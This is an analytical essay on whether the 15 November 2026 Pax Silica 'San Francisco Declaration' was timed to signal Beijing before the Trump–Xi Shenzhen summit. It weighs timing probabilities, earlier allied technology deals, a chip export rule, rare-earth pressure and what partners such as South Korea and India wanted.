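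The two tracks looked different that week. On Sunday an under secretary signed a text about hostile actors, and on Thursday Trump issued a joint declaration with Xi and Vladimir Putin, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The contrast might reflect poor coordination, or the White House might have seen no conflict between building a coalition against Chinese supply chains and appearing on good terms with Xi. But it does not show that nobody in the White House had approved the date. Officials preparing a presidential trip normally want to know what other departments are about to announce concerning the host, so it would be surprising if none of them had heard about a ten-country declaration.

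### How often a signing would precede a summit by chance

It is possible to get a rough idea of how surprising the date is. Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026. If the four days before each one count as its window, the windows cover 12 of the year's 365 days, and a signing on a random day has a chance of 12/365, or 3.3%, of falling into one. For *n* signings on independent random days, the chance that at least one falls into a window is

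1 − (1 − 12/365)^*n*

The formula works by finding the chance that every signing misses and subtracting it from one. With six signings it gives about 18%.

There were about ten signing events in 2026: seven by individual countries between January and May, the June gathering, Italy's accession and the San Francisco signing. The chance of at least one coincidence among them is about 28%.

That figure depends heavily on which events count and how long before a summit a signing would still look suspicious:

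| Signings counted | 4-day window | 7-day window | 14-day window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| San Francisco alone | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| San Francisco and the June gathering | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| All ten events | 28% | 45% | 71% |

The bottom row is right for someone who would have been equally suspicious of any Pax Silica signing shortly before a summit. Norway joined in early May, less than two weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing, so with the widest window its signing would also count as a pre-summit move. It is very unlikely that Norway signed to warn Xi. But a declaration by ten governments is a bigger event than one country's accession, so the middle row is probably closer to most people's judgment. The top row is too demanding, since people singled out the San Francisco signing partly because of its timing.

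All these figures are based on random dates, but governments avoid August and the Christmas holidays, and the big international meetings cluster in the autumn. Signings and summits therefore fall in the same weeks more often than they would by chance.

Suppose that Helberg wanted a Sunday after the midterm elections of 3 November and before the anniversary, and that he avoided Thanksgiving weekend. That leaves 8, 15 and 22 November and 6 December. One of these four Sundays falls in the four days before the Shenzhen summit, so these ordinary constraints would raise the chance of a coincidence from 3% to 25%. The assumptions favour coincidence as an explanation, because nobody knows whether he insisted on a Sunday or wanted to wait for the elections.

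However, diplomats who want a summit to go smoothly often try to keep irritating announcements away from it. If the State Department usually did this, a signing four days before the Shenzhen summit would be less likely to happen by accident than the calendar alone suggests, and so would be better evidence that someone wanted it close to the summit.

The date of the summit was also public, since the host of an APEC meeting announces the dates months ahead. Helberg's office could easily have timed the signing for the week of the Shenzhen summit, but it could just as easily have known about the summit and not cared. Advance knowledge therefore makes a deliberate choice possible, but not much more likely than the alternatives.

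If officials who wanted Beijing to notice were certain to pick those four days, a 3% to 25% chance of accidental timing gives a likelihood ratio of between 4 and 30 for the odds rule. But a signing on 8 November would have served them nearly as well, and if they had an even chance of choosing that later date, the ratio falls to between 2 and 15. The lower part of that range is more believable because nobody picks the date of a diplomatic retreat at random from the whole year. The timing is some evidence that the choice was deliberate, but a reader who doubted that beforehand could reasonably still doubt it.

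### Whether the founding declaration offers a precedent

The Elcano Royal Institute judged the founding declaration of December 2025 to be mainly a signal, which suggests that the second may have been too.

Elcano's description fits the founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, well. It opens with the signatories affirming shared commitments, recognising the importance of reliable supply chains and stating their belief that AI will bring growth. These statements make the signatories' positions public without obliging them to do anything. The San Francisco Declaration is also non-binding, so Elcano's judgement applies to it too in this broad sense.

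Pax Silica's founding declaration revealed that a coalition existed and that seven governments were willing to put their names to it. By November 2026, Beijing already knew that all ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration belonged to Pax Silica, and roughly what they thought about dependence on a single supplier, so their signing another text could not be news in the same way. The new declaration's definitions and working groups are more useful to the officials running the programme than to a foreign government trying to judge the coalition's resolve.

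The San Francisco Declaration could signal alignment without being a signal about the summit. No Trump–Xi meeting closely followed the founding declaration, so it is not a precedent for timing a declaration to influence a summit. If anything, it shows that Washington was prepared to produce this kind of document without a summit to influence.

### Choosing the date, accepting it and being noticed

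People who call the signing a pre-summit signal may mean any of three things:

- Officials chose the date, at least partly, so that Beijing would notice the signing before Trump met Xi.
- Officials knew that the summit was four days away and went ahead anyway.
- Beijing or others took the signing as a signal, whatever the officials intended.

These can all be true at once, but they need different evidence.

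A deliberate choice of date is the hardest to establish, and the calendar alone supports it only modestly. An internal message proposing the date because of Shenzhen would settle the question, as would an official's later account. Evidence that Helberg had moved the retreat from another week would strengthen the case considerably, especially if he did so after the summit arrangements were firm.

US officials almost certainly knew about the summit when they went ahead with the signing. APEC's dates were public, and a senior State Department official is very unlikely to have overlooked a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. Beijing can infer only that Washington did not think the signing was worth delaying for the sake of the talks. The administration may have been willing to annoy Xi, or it may have expected him hardly to notice.

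The signing clearly affected how some people saw the summit. The Korean reports are direct evidence of this, but poor evidence of what Helberg intended. The connection also appeared in China. On 2 December, two weeks after the leaders met, *地缘技术｜打造科技-产业外交新模式* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), opened its analysis of Pax Silica with the APEC meeting in Shenzhen. That does not show that Chinese officials had read the signing as a message before the talks, since an analyst writing in December would naturally begin with the previous month's main diplomatic event.

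Chinese officials could have drawn conclusions from the declaration without knowing why it was signed that weekend. They might even have taken it more seriously if they thought the timing had nothing to do with the summit. A signing staged for the summit could be a bargaining move that Washington would drop once it had secured a supply of rare earths, but if the signing was a routine part of a State Department programme, the programme would probably continue whatever Trump and Xi agreed.

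## Technology agreements with Seoul and Tokyo before the October 2025 Trump–Xi meeting

If Washington regularly signed agreements with allies just before Trump met Xi, the timing of the San Francisco signing would be less likely to be a coincidence. The closest earlier case is from October 2025, when the United States signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea in the two days before the Busan meeting, and minerals agreements with several partners in the ten days before it.

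### What the partners signed

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed both technology agreements. He signed one in Tokyo on 28 October with Onoda Kimi, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and the other in Gyeongju the next day with Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents the agreements as a pair, covering AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, space and 6G.

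The AI passage in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) is quite close to the San Francisco Declaration. Japan and the United States intend to enforce their existing "protection measures" rigorously, strengthen them for sensitive technologies and make the AI supply chain more resilient. They also want to export everything from chips to applications, so that other countries adopt an AI ecosystem the two of them lead. The memorandum does not name China.

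The agreement creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Either government can leave by giving notice, and cooperation ends 180 days after that notice if they cannot agree on a date. The agreement is about as weak a costly signal as the San Francisco Declaration.

The Korean memorandum is nearly identical to the Japanese one in structure and scope, according to Heidlage and Ngiow in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, a client note from the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. It is also non-binding. Its aims include enforcing "compute protection", according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. The United States and South Korea also intend to explore joint AI export deals "across Asia and beyond", as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Exports Included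 in Agreements with Japan and Korea*.

The Japanese memorandum never uses the term "export controls", and the White House's wording on the Korean one is uncertain. The White House web page refers to strengthening both countries' "technology protections and enforcement", but a news report, *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea*, quotes an almost identical sentence from a White House release with "export controls" in place of "technology protections". An official also described the deal to reporters as tightening export controls on AI, according to Firstpost's *Trump in Seoul* (2025). The White House therefore probably used "export controls" first and softened the wording later. Officials who wanted Beijing to notice tighter controls would have had good reason to keep the original term.

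The minerals agreements are more plausible as signals. Trump and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, personally signed a framework on rare earths in Tokyo on 28 October. The two countries aimed to provide financial support to selected projects within six months and to consider coordinating their stockpiles, according to Reuters' *U.S, Japan leaders sign rare earths, nuclear power deal* (2025). Trump had signed minerals agreements with Malaysia and Thailand in Kuala Lumpur two days earlier, and one with Australia at the White House on 20 October.

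Trump was also about to bargain with Xi over rare earths, and a leader who signs an agreement in person has more to lose by not acting on it. However, mines and refineries take years to build, so none of these agreements could have reduced China's leverage before the two men met in Busan.

### How the press read the agreements

On 25 October, before the US and Japan signed their technology memorandum, the Yomiuri Shimbun and other Japanese newspapers reported that its purpose was to counter China's growing influence in advanced technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US, Japan to Sign Memorandum on Seven Fields Including AI*. The same article says the two countries planned to explore cooperation on chips for AI-powered weapons. The signed text covers advanced chips but does not mention weapons.

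The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025) described the Korean agreement's plan for a regional AI ecosystem as made "with China in mind", but did not say whose view this was. Firstpost wrote that Trump had increased economic pressure on Beijing before the meeting by signing trade and minerals deals. Reuters, more cautiously, mentioned the coming Xi meeting in its headline but noted that Trump and Takaichi had made no direct public mention of China.

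At a regional summit in Malaysia, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, urged South Korea and Japan to do more on scientific and technological cooperation. The Asia Business Daily interpreted this as wariness about the American agreements. That may be right, but a Chinese premier could easily make the same appeal in any year.

Heidlage and Ngiow connect the agreements to the summit most directly. They say the tour concentrated on partnerships and supply chains "in anticipation of" the meeting with Xi, and that the deals "built up to" it. They wrote after the event and cite no official who described the plan that way. Because the Xi meeting was the last big item on Trump's itinerary, anything he signed earlier in the week would look like a build-up to it.

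### What Trump and Xi agreed in Busan

Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) described the core of the trade truce as a pause in China's rare-earth controls in exchange for a rollback of American restrictions on Chinese companies. So Washington agreed to loosen one of its export rules a day after signing the second of two memoranda on stricter technology protection. China also promised to let the chipmaker Nexperia resume shipments from its Chinese factories, which supply simple chips to manufacturers around the world.

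Negotiators had already settled the outline of this bargain in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, before Kratsios signed the technology agreements in Tokyo and Gyeongju. Trump told reporters on his way to South Korea that the two sides had been talking and he was not walking into the meeting "cold". The agreements are therefore unlikely to have changed the terms, although Chinese negotiators who read the Japanese press would have known that one was coming.

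The White House fact sheet on the Busan meeting ends by listing the agreements with Malaysia, Japan and South Korea as further wins from the same trip, without suggesting that they influenced Xi. Since the White House claims credit for almost everything else in the fact sheet, the omission is weak evidence that officials had not used the agreements as leverage.

### Trump signed something at every stop

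A simpler explanation for the dates is that Trump was touring the region. He went from Malaysia to Japan to South Korea, and he or his officials signed agreements in each country. The Yomiuri and other papers had reported that officials would sign the Japanese memorandum on the day Trump met Takaichi.

Most of the agreements signed on the tour had little to do with AI. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, lists ten, of which two are the technology memoranda, two concern minerals and six concern trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* lists the Korean technology agreement alongside deals that were not taken as messages to Xi, including 103 Boeing aircraft, long-term gas purchases and a $5 billion shipyard plan.

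Washington had signed the same kind of technology agreement with Britain in September 2025, during Trump's state visit there, six weeks before Busan. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, notes that the Japanese and South Korean agreements are very similar to it. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official quoted in the article, saw much in common with the non-binding quantum statements of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. An older science agreement with Japan was close to expiring, and Donovan thought the new memorandum might signal an intention to extend it.

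When Kratsios explained the Japanese deal in Tokyo, he said the administration rejected "global governance of AI innovation" and preferred bilateral agreements. China had proposed a global AI organisation that July, so he was presumably disagreeing with Beijing, among others. But he was stating a general policy rather than one specific to China.

The White House drew up the itinerary and may have wanted Trump to see his allies first, but its choices were limited. Malaysia was hosting a regional summit at the start of the week and South Korea was hosting APEC at the end, and Japan was a natural stop in between.

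Trump signed the Australian agreement in Washington during a visit by the Australian prime minister, so the tour does not explain its timing. Beijing's announcement of new rare-earth controls on 9 October is a likelier explanation. The controls gave every buyer a reason to finish negotiations with other suppliers, and they became the most urgent problem for Trump and Xi. If so, the minerals agreements and the Busan bargain came close together because both were responses to the controls, even if nobody intended the agreements as a message about the bargain.

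### The weeks before the Beijing and Washington summits

If the administration regularly signed technology agreements with allies before Trump met Xi, there should be similar agreements before the two summits that followed Busan.

Norway joined Pax Silica on 6 May 2026, a week before Trump arrived in Beijing. This was the only possible signal before that summit, and a minor one, but neither side's stated reasons concerned the summit. *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) reported that Helberg valued Norway's sovereign wealth fund and minerals. Norway's trade minister hoped for better market access (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). Three days after Trump left China, Helberg was in the Philippines inspecting the site of the proposed Pax Silica hub, which suggests that the summit did not determine his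 schedule.

Washington put pressure on China before that summit, but it mostly acted alone. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists Treasury sanctions on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, federal prosecutors also unsealed charges against a California mayor accused of acting as an illegal Chinese agent. The sanctions imposed real costs, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply with them. American officials had stronger ways to show resolve before meeting Xi than signing a memorandum with an ally.

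No comparable allied agreement seems to have preceded Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American and Chinese trade officials met in New York beforehand, and the leaders then approved $30 billion of reciprocal tariff reductions, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, wrote that the visit showcased personal diplomacy but brought no big economic breakthrough.

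The leaders also agreed to hold the next round of a US–China dialogue on AI in November. This could support the view that the San Francisco signing was deliberate, since November may have been a better time than September to show a united front on AI. But AI was also on the agenda in September.

### A steady flow, with a cluster in October 2025

Most of the agreements were signed at times far from any meeting with Xi. The EU, for example, signed in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) connects that signature to the Commission's newly adopted package on technological sovereignty.

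| Agreement | Date | Days until the next Trump–Xi summit |
|---|---|---:|
| Technology deal with Britain | 18 September 2025 | 42 |
| Minerals deal with Australia | 20 October 2025 | 10 |
| Minerals deals with Malaysia and Thailand | 26 October 2025 | 4 |
| Technology and minerals deals with Japan | 28 October 2025 | 2 |
| Technology deal with South Korea | 29 October 2025 | 1 |
| Founding of Pax Silica | 12 December 2025 | 152 |
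| Qatar and the UAE join | mid-January 2026 | about 120 |
| India joins | 20 February 2026 | 82 |
| Sweden joins | 17 March 2026 | 57 |
| Finland and the Philippines join | 16–17 April 2026 | about 26 |
| Norway joins | 6 May 2026 | 7 |
| The EU and others join | late June 2026 | about 90 |
| Italy joins | 31 July 2026 | 54 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 4 |

Six of the 14 rows fall within two weeks of a summit, but four of those six come from October 2025, when Trump was travelling and China had just announced its rare-earth controls. The other two are Norway and the San Francisco Declaration.

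Officials probably don't make a firm habit of arranging substantial allied agreements before Trump's meetings with Xi, since none preceded the Beijing or Washington summits. If they arranged one before 80% of the meetings, the chance of finding none before either summit would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they did so before only half of the meetings, the chance would be 25%, so they may still use the tactic occasionally.

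The agreements are best described as a steady flow, with some falling near summits and one cluster that Trump's travels and the rare-earth shock mostly explain. The October 2025 agreements are therefore only slight evidence of a deliberate signal in November 2026. They do show that the administration saw no need to keep such agreements away from a meeting with Xi, which makes it more plausible that the San Francisco date was a coincidence. Beijing also knew from experience that such agreements need not prevent a deal, since Xi had got his truce after Washington signed with Tokyo and Seoul.

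The comparison is imperfect because Trump's tour of Asia could explain when the October 2025 agreements were signed, while no presidential visit set the date of Helberg's San Francisco ceremony. But Trump also attended a regional summit that month in the Philippines, a Pax Silica member, and the White House could have had him sign something there in person, as he did in Tokyo. Officials trying to repeat October 2025 as a signal to Xi would probably have preferred that to a ceremony led by an under secretary.

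## Chip export limits and rare-earth demands before Shenzhen

On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco ceremony, the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. American negotiators had also complained for weeks that China was not delivering the rare earths it had promised under the trade truce. Beijing had more reason to notice the rule or the complaints than the declaration. If all three were part of one campaign, the declaration's date would look much less like a coincidence.

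### What changed on 16 November

The United States already banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the new rule would prevent companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

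The main provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to these data centres, and the operators must check who their customers are and who controls them.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce believes these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Chips for US-based companies operating there are exempt.

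The rule defines "a lot of computing power" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

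*Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips. The biggest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a modest service but would struggle to train a leading model on them.

News reports disagree about when the rule took effect. The Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately, and Inquisitr that it would do so after 90 days. According to the most detailed account, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), it took effect on 19 November, and existing operators had 90 days from then to obtain licences. Trump met Xi that day, but the timing may mean very little, since agencies often announce a rule a few days before it formally takes effect.

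Washington had been moving in this direction for months. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips sent to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought for their own foreign offices. The November rule extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rented from other owners.

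### Why the rule came out that week

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department has not publicly accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

The resignation came during a long argument within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted tighter controls on overseas data centres. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because he feared more trade tension with China. Axios reported that Trump had approved action three times over the past year while Commerce delayed, according to Inquisitr.

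Lutnick's position became much harder to defend after the press covered Megaspeed. Bessent publicly criticised Lutnick's department, and a group of senators wrote to Commerce on the day Huang resigned, asking it to address remote access and smuggling. When the rule appeared four days later, Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

American reporters mostly attributed the rule's timing to the scandal. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of the Huang affair's influence on policy. The summary of *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the two in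 its headline.

This explanation is convincing because officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages of export regulations in four days. They probably had most of a draft already, and the scandal removed the obstacle to publishing it.

The summit could still have affected the decision. Commerce issued an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual public comment period and choose almost any date. It could have waited a week for Trump to come home. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a reprinted agency story, a senior official told CNN that some in the administration expected Beijing to hold back its response until after the visit. So at least some officials had considered the rule's effect on the summit and accepted the risk. Those who favoured tighter controls may also have wanted the rule in place before Trump could trade it away in Shenzhen,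 though this is speculation.

### What Washington wanted on rare earths

On 6 November, Bessent and Greer called He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads trade talks with the United States. They told him that China had to carry out its Busan commitments immediately, particularly on rare earths, other critical minerals and farm purchases, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). American companies had complained that they still could not get enough of the minerals.

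China's soybean promise was easier to check than its rare-earth promise. Bessent said in September that China was buying the agreed amount of soybeans, although it was behind on a separate pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. For rare earths, China promised to issue general export licences, but the White House's account of the deal gave no tonnage. Chinese officials could therefore issue licences and claim to comply while American factories remained short of rare earths.

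The available figures suggest that the shortage was real, but they differ a lot in how bad they make it look:

- US rare-earth imports were still nearly 75% below their level before China's restrictions, a year after Busan. This comes from a CSIS analysis by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin, summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).
- China exported 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to Chinese customs data in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

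The two figures probably measure different things, since magnets are a finished product and the CSIS figure is for rare earths more generally. CSIS compares imports with the period before the restrictions, whereas August 2025 came several months after China first imposed them. A fall of 20% in one month could also just reflect the timing of a few large orders. The magnet data alone would not show that China had broken the truce, but they would worry a manufacturer with only a few weeks' stock.

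Before the summit, Washington was also urging China to export more rare earths to US partners such as Japan, Herald Business reported. According to CSIS, China's selective controls had hit the United States and Japan hardest. Japanese factories supply parts and materials to American companies, so a shortage in Japan can soon affect those companies too. The demand also gave Tokyo some evidence that working with Washington brought benefits, which makes Japan another likely audience for the declaration.

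On the call, China responded mainly with its own complaints, expressing "serious concern" about recent US trade restrictions, although He agreed to keep talking. The day before, its commerce ministry had said China was open to buying more American farm goods, but only if both sides carried out their planned tariff cuts.

The main American threat was to let the truce expire. The day after the summit, Greer said the two governments had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions, but in September they extended the truce by only two months, until 10 January, because of concerns about compliance. He said a further extension would largely depend on whether the United States got rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need" (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

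Carrying out this threat could hurt American manufacturers, because if the truce ended, Beijing could bring back the sweeping export controls it suspended after Busan and leave them with even fewer rare earths. The short extension gives Washington regular opportunities to complain, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that Trump would choose a worse shortage over another extension.

### Which move said more about American resolve

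The three moves differ in their likely audiences, their costs and how Washington could retreat from them.

| Move | Likely audiences | Cost to the United States | How Washington could retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration | Partner governments, Congress, possibly Beijing | Staff time and travel | Let the working groups lapse |
| Chip rule | Exporters, data-centre operators, Congress, Beijing | Lost sales, compliance work, possible retaliation | Issue another rule or grant licences generously |
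| Rare-earth demand | Beijing, American manufacturers, Japan | Little at first, but higher tariffs and scarcer minerals if the truce ends | Extend the truce anyway |

Of the three, only the chip rule legally binds American companies, and exporters who ignore it can face penalties. Outsiders can also check compliance with its technical threshold, which they can't do with the declaration's general criteria.

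It also has a real commercial cost, although the amount is hard to estimate. Megaspeed reportedly arranged orders of nearly $12 billion for Nvidia chips destined for Chinese companies. Suppose the rule blocked orders worth *S*, and Nvidia could sell a share *r* of those chips to other customers at the same price. The lost revenue would be

*S* × (1 − *r*)

If *S* were $12 billion and Nvidia could resell 90% of the chips, it would lose $1.2 billion. AI chips have been scarce enough that Nvidia could possibly resell more than that. Even so, the loss would be far larger than anything American companies gave up because of the declaration.

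The rule's bigger drawback may have been the risk of Chinese retaliation. The administration needed more rare earths from China and a calm summit in Shenzhen, and the rule threatened both. If a calm summit had been its main goal, it would have waited to issue the rule.

But Beijing also had good reason to see the November rule as something Trump might later trade away, because this administration has often loosened chip controls. In 2025 it let a Biden-era policy on chip exports lapse. After Busan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the administration's own rule on affiliates of restricted companies for a year. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

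The Nvidia scandal weakened the signal too. Let *b* be the domestic political benefit of acting, such as ending a week of bad headlines. With *V* as the value of winning the dispute and *c* as the cost of the act, as before, a government acts if *V* + *b* is greater than *c*. The act therefore separates resolute governments from the rest only if

*V*(low) + *b* < *c* < *V*(high) + *b*

When *b* is large, even a government that cares little about the dispute with China will issue the rule, so Beijing learns less from the rule. In mid-November *b* was probably quite large. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were demanding action.

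Those same pressures could make the rule harder to withdraw. Trump would have to explain to Congress, soon after the Megaspeed affair, why Chinese companies should again be able to rent chips they could not buy. He did not have to justify the January easing in this way.

Trump made the message less clear. On the day the rule came out, he told reporters that relations with China were very good. He also said that one of his two secretaries wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", and that he understood both sides. Greer also played the rule down after the summit, saying it closed loopholes, applied to 20 to 25 countries and still let China apply for the chips it could already buy.

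Beijing could learn considerably more from the chip rule than from the declaration. The rule showed that officials who wanted tighter controls could now overrule the Commerce Department, even days before a summit. It was weaker evidence about Trump, who could still side with Lutnick the next time. The declaration revealed little about those officials' influence or about Trump, and it was one of many such agreements. Baskaran has counted more than 40 on critical minerals in Trump's second term, most of them not legally binding.

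### Whether the moves were coordinated

Some signs suggest a common plan. Rubio pushed for the chip rule, and Helberg works in Rubio's department. Both the rule and the declaration are meant to keep rivals from obtaining sensitive technology through third countries. The shortage of rare earths also gave the signatories a practical reason to look for other suppliers while Bessent and Greer were pressing China to release more.

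The rule and the declaration both use the term "super intelligence", but September's executive order explains that.

The order of events is the best evidence against coordination. Helberg must have invited officials from nine other governments well before 12 November, and he could hardly have known that Huang would resign that day. If the resignation prompted the rule's publication, the signing and the rule fell one day apart largely by chance, and the rule is not evidence that Helberg chose his date because of Xi.

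American officials also do not appear to have presented the moves as a package. The White House said before the trip that AI would not be on the agenda in Shenzhen, although the leaders discussed it anyway. That statement would have been odd if the White House had spent the week building up pressure on AI.

Washington was also conciliatory in the same weeks. On 9 November the two governments formalised the extension of the truce, and China extended its pause on rare-earth controls, according to the headline and summary of *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that a new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November. Greer later said that the United States had already made about half of its planned tariff cuts.

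Bessent and Lutnick's public quarrel does not look like part of a deliberate strategy, though these steps could have been, since governments often combine pressure with concessions. Bessent attacked Lutnick's department a few days before both men went to China with Trump.

Singapore's treatment also makes a joint plan seem unlikely. Singapore signed the declaration on Sunday, and on Monday Commerce put it on a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. The week before, Singapore had confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about exported servers. An official coordinating the two announcements would probably have warned Helberg that one of his ten signatories was about to appear on the list, and might have asked for the announcements to be a few days apart.

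## What South Korea, India and European governments wanted from the declaration

If Washington was rallying allies against China, their reasons for signing should reflect that. "Allies" is a loose term here, because only four of the nine partners (Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea) have mutual-defence treaties with the United States. India avoids formal alliances, and Singapore and the Gulf states do a lot of business with China.

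A partner might have signed to help contain China, but it might also have wanted American chips, investment and some influence over rules that Washington would otherwise write alone. Neither Seoul nor New Delhi appears to have publicly explained its November signature, so the best evidence is what these governments asked for earlier in the year.

### South Korea and President Lee's own declaration

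South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had issued a separate San Francisco declaration on 24 July 2026, in a speech to business leaders. No other government signed it. Lee (2026), in *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, promised that South Korea would become "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". He offered foreign companies a trusted place to make AI chips. He also said that Koreans would adopt AI faster than anyone else and would help other countries develop their own AI markets.

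The November signatories agreed to protect technology from hostile actors, but President Lee was asking companies to invest. He wanted a global AI market "in which all nations can participate", and did not mention China or a need to keep technology from anyone.

The event where he spoke came with $950 billion of new AI initiatives, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee, two analysts at the Asia Society. More than half of that was a $500 billion deal between Nvidia and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Announcements of this size usually cover many years and are not always fulfilled, but even a small part of the total would far exceed the $250 million that the State Department has proposed for Pax Silica's fund.

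Seoul already had that deal when it signed the declaration in November, so getting the deal was not its reason for signing. But the deal shows how much Korean companies could lose if relations with Washington worsened. Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI chips, and their most important customers for it are American.

South Korean companies are also exposed to China. Samsung has a large memory factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix has one in Wuxi, and Korean manufacturers buy rare earths and most of their graphite from Chinese suppliers. Beijing has punished South Korea before. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Chinese tour groups stopped coming and Chinese officials closed many of the supermarkets that the Korean retailer Lotte ran in China.

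A government in this position would like both powers to keep trading with it. Chanlett-Avery and her co-author write that South Korea has long sided with Washington on security while keeping essential economic ties with Beijing. They add that President Lee has been widening his options to hedge against an unpredictable Trump, and that he visited China in 2026 as well as Japan, India and several South-East Asian countries.

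The November declaration suits that policy fairly well. Signing it placed South Korea among the trusted suppliers, as President Lee wanted, without requiring it to name China or promise to stop any particular sale. Seoul had already accepted similar language in the founding declaration and in its October 2025 technology agreement with Washington, so it conceded little by doing so again. Refusing to sign would have drawn more attention, because all the other founders signed.

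Korean officials also had a practical reason to take part. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea with American technology. Joining a working group on technology security would give Seoul a chance to hear about the next such rule early, and perhaps to argue against it.

That is a guess about Seoul's thinking, but an Emirati official has said much the same about his own government. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, as wanting trusted partners to be part of the process. He said everyone could then apply similar standards to sensitive technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

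### India's late entry

India was not part of Pax Silica when it began in December 2025, and some Indians worried that their country had missed its chance to shape chip supply chains. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the United States would invite India to join. India signed on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi.

In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) writes that the choice of an AI summit made sense. Pax Silica's founding declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once, although Indian newspapers had treated it as a club for chipmakers.

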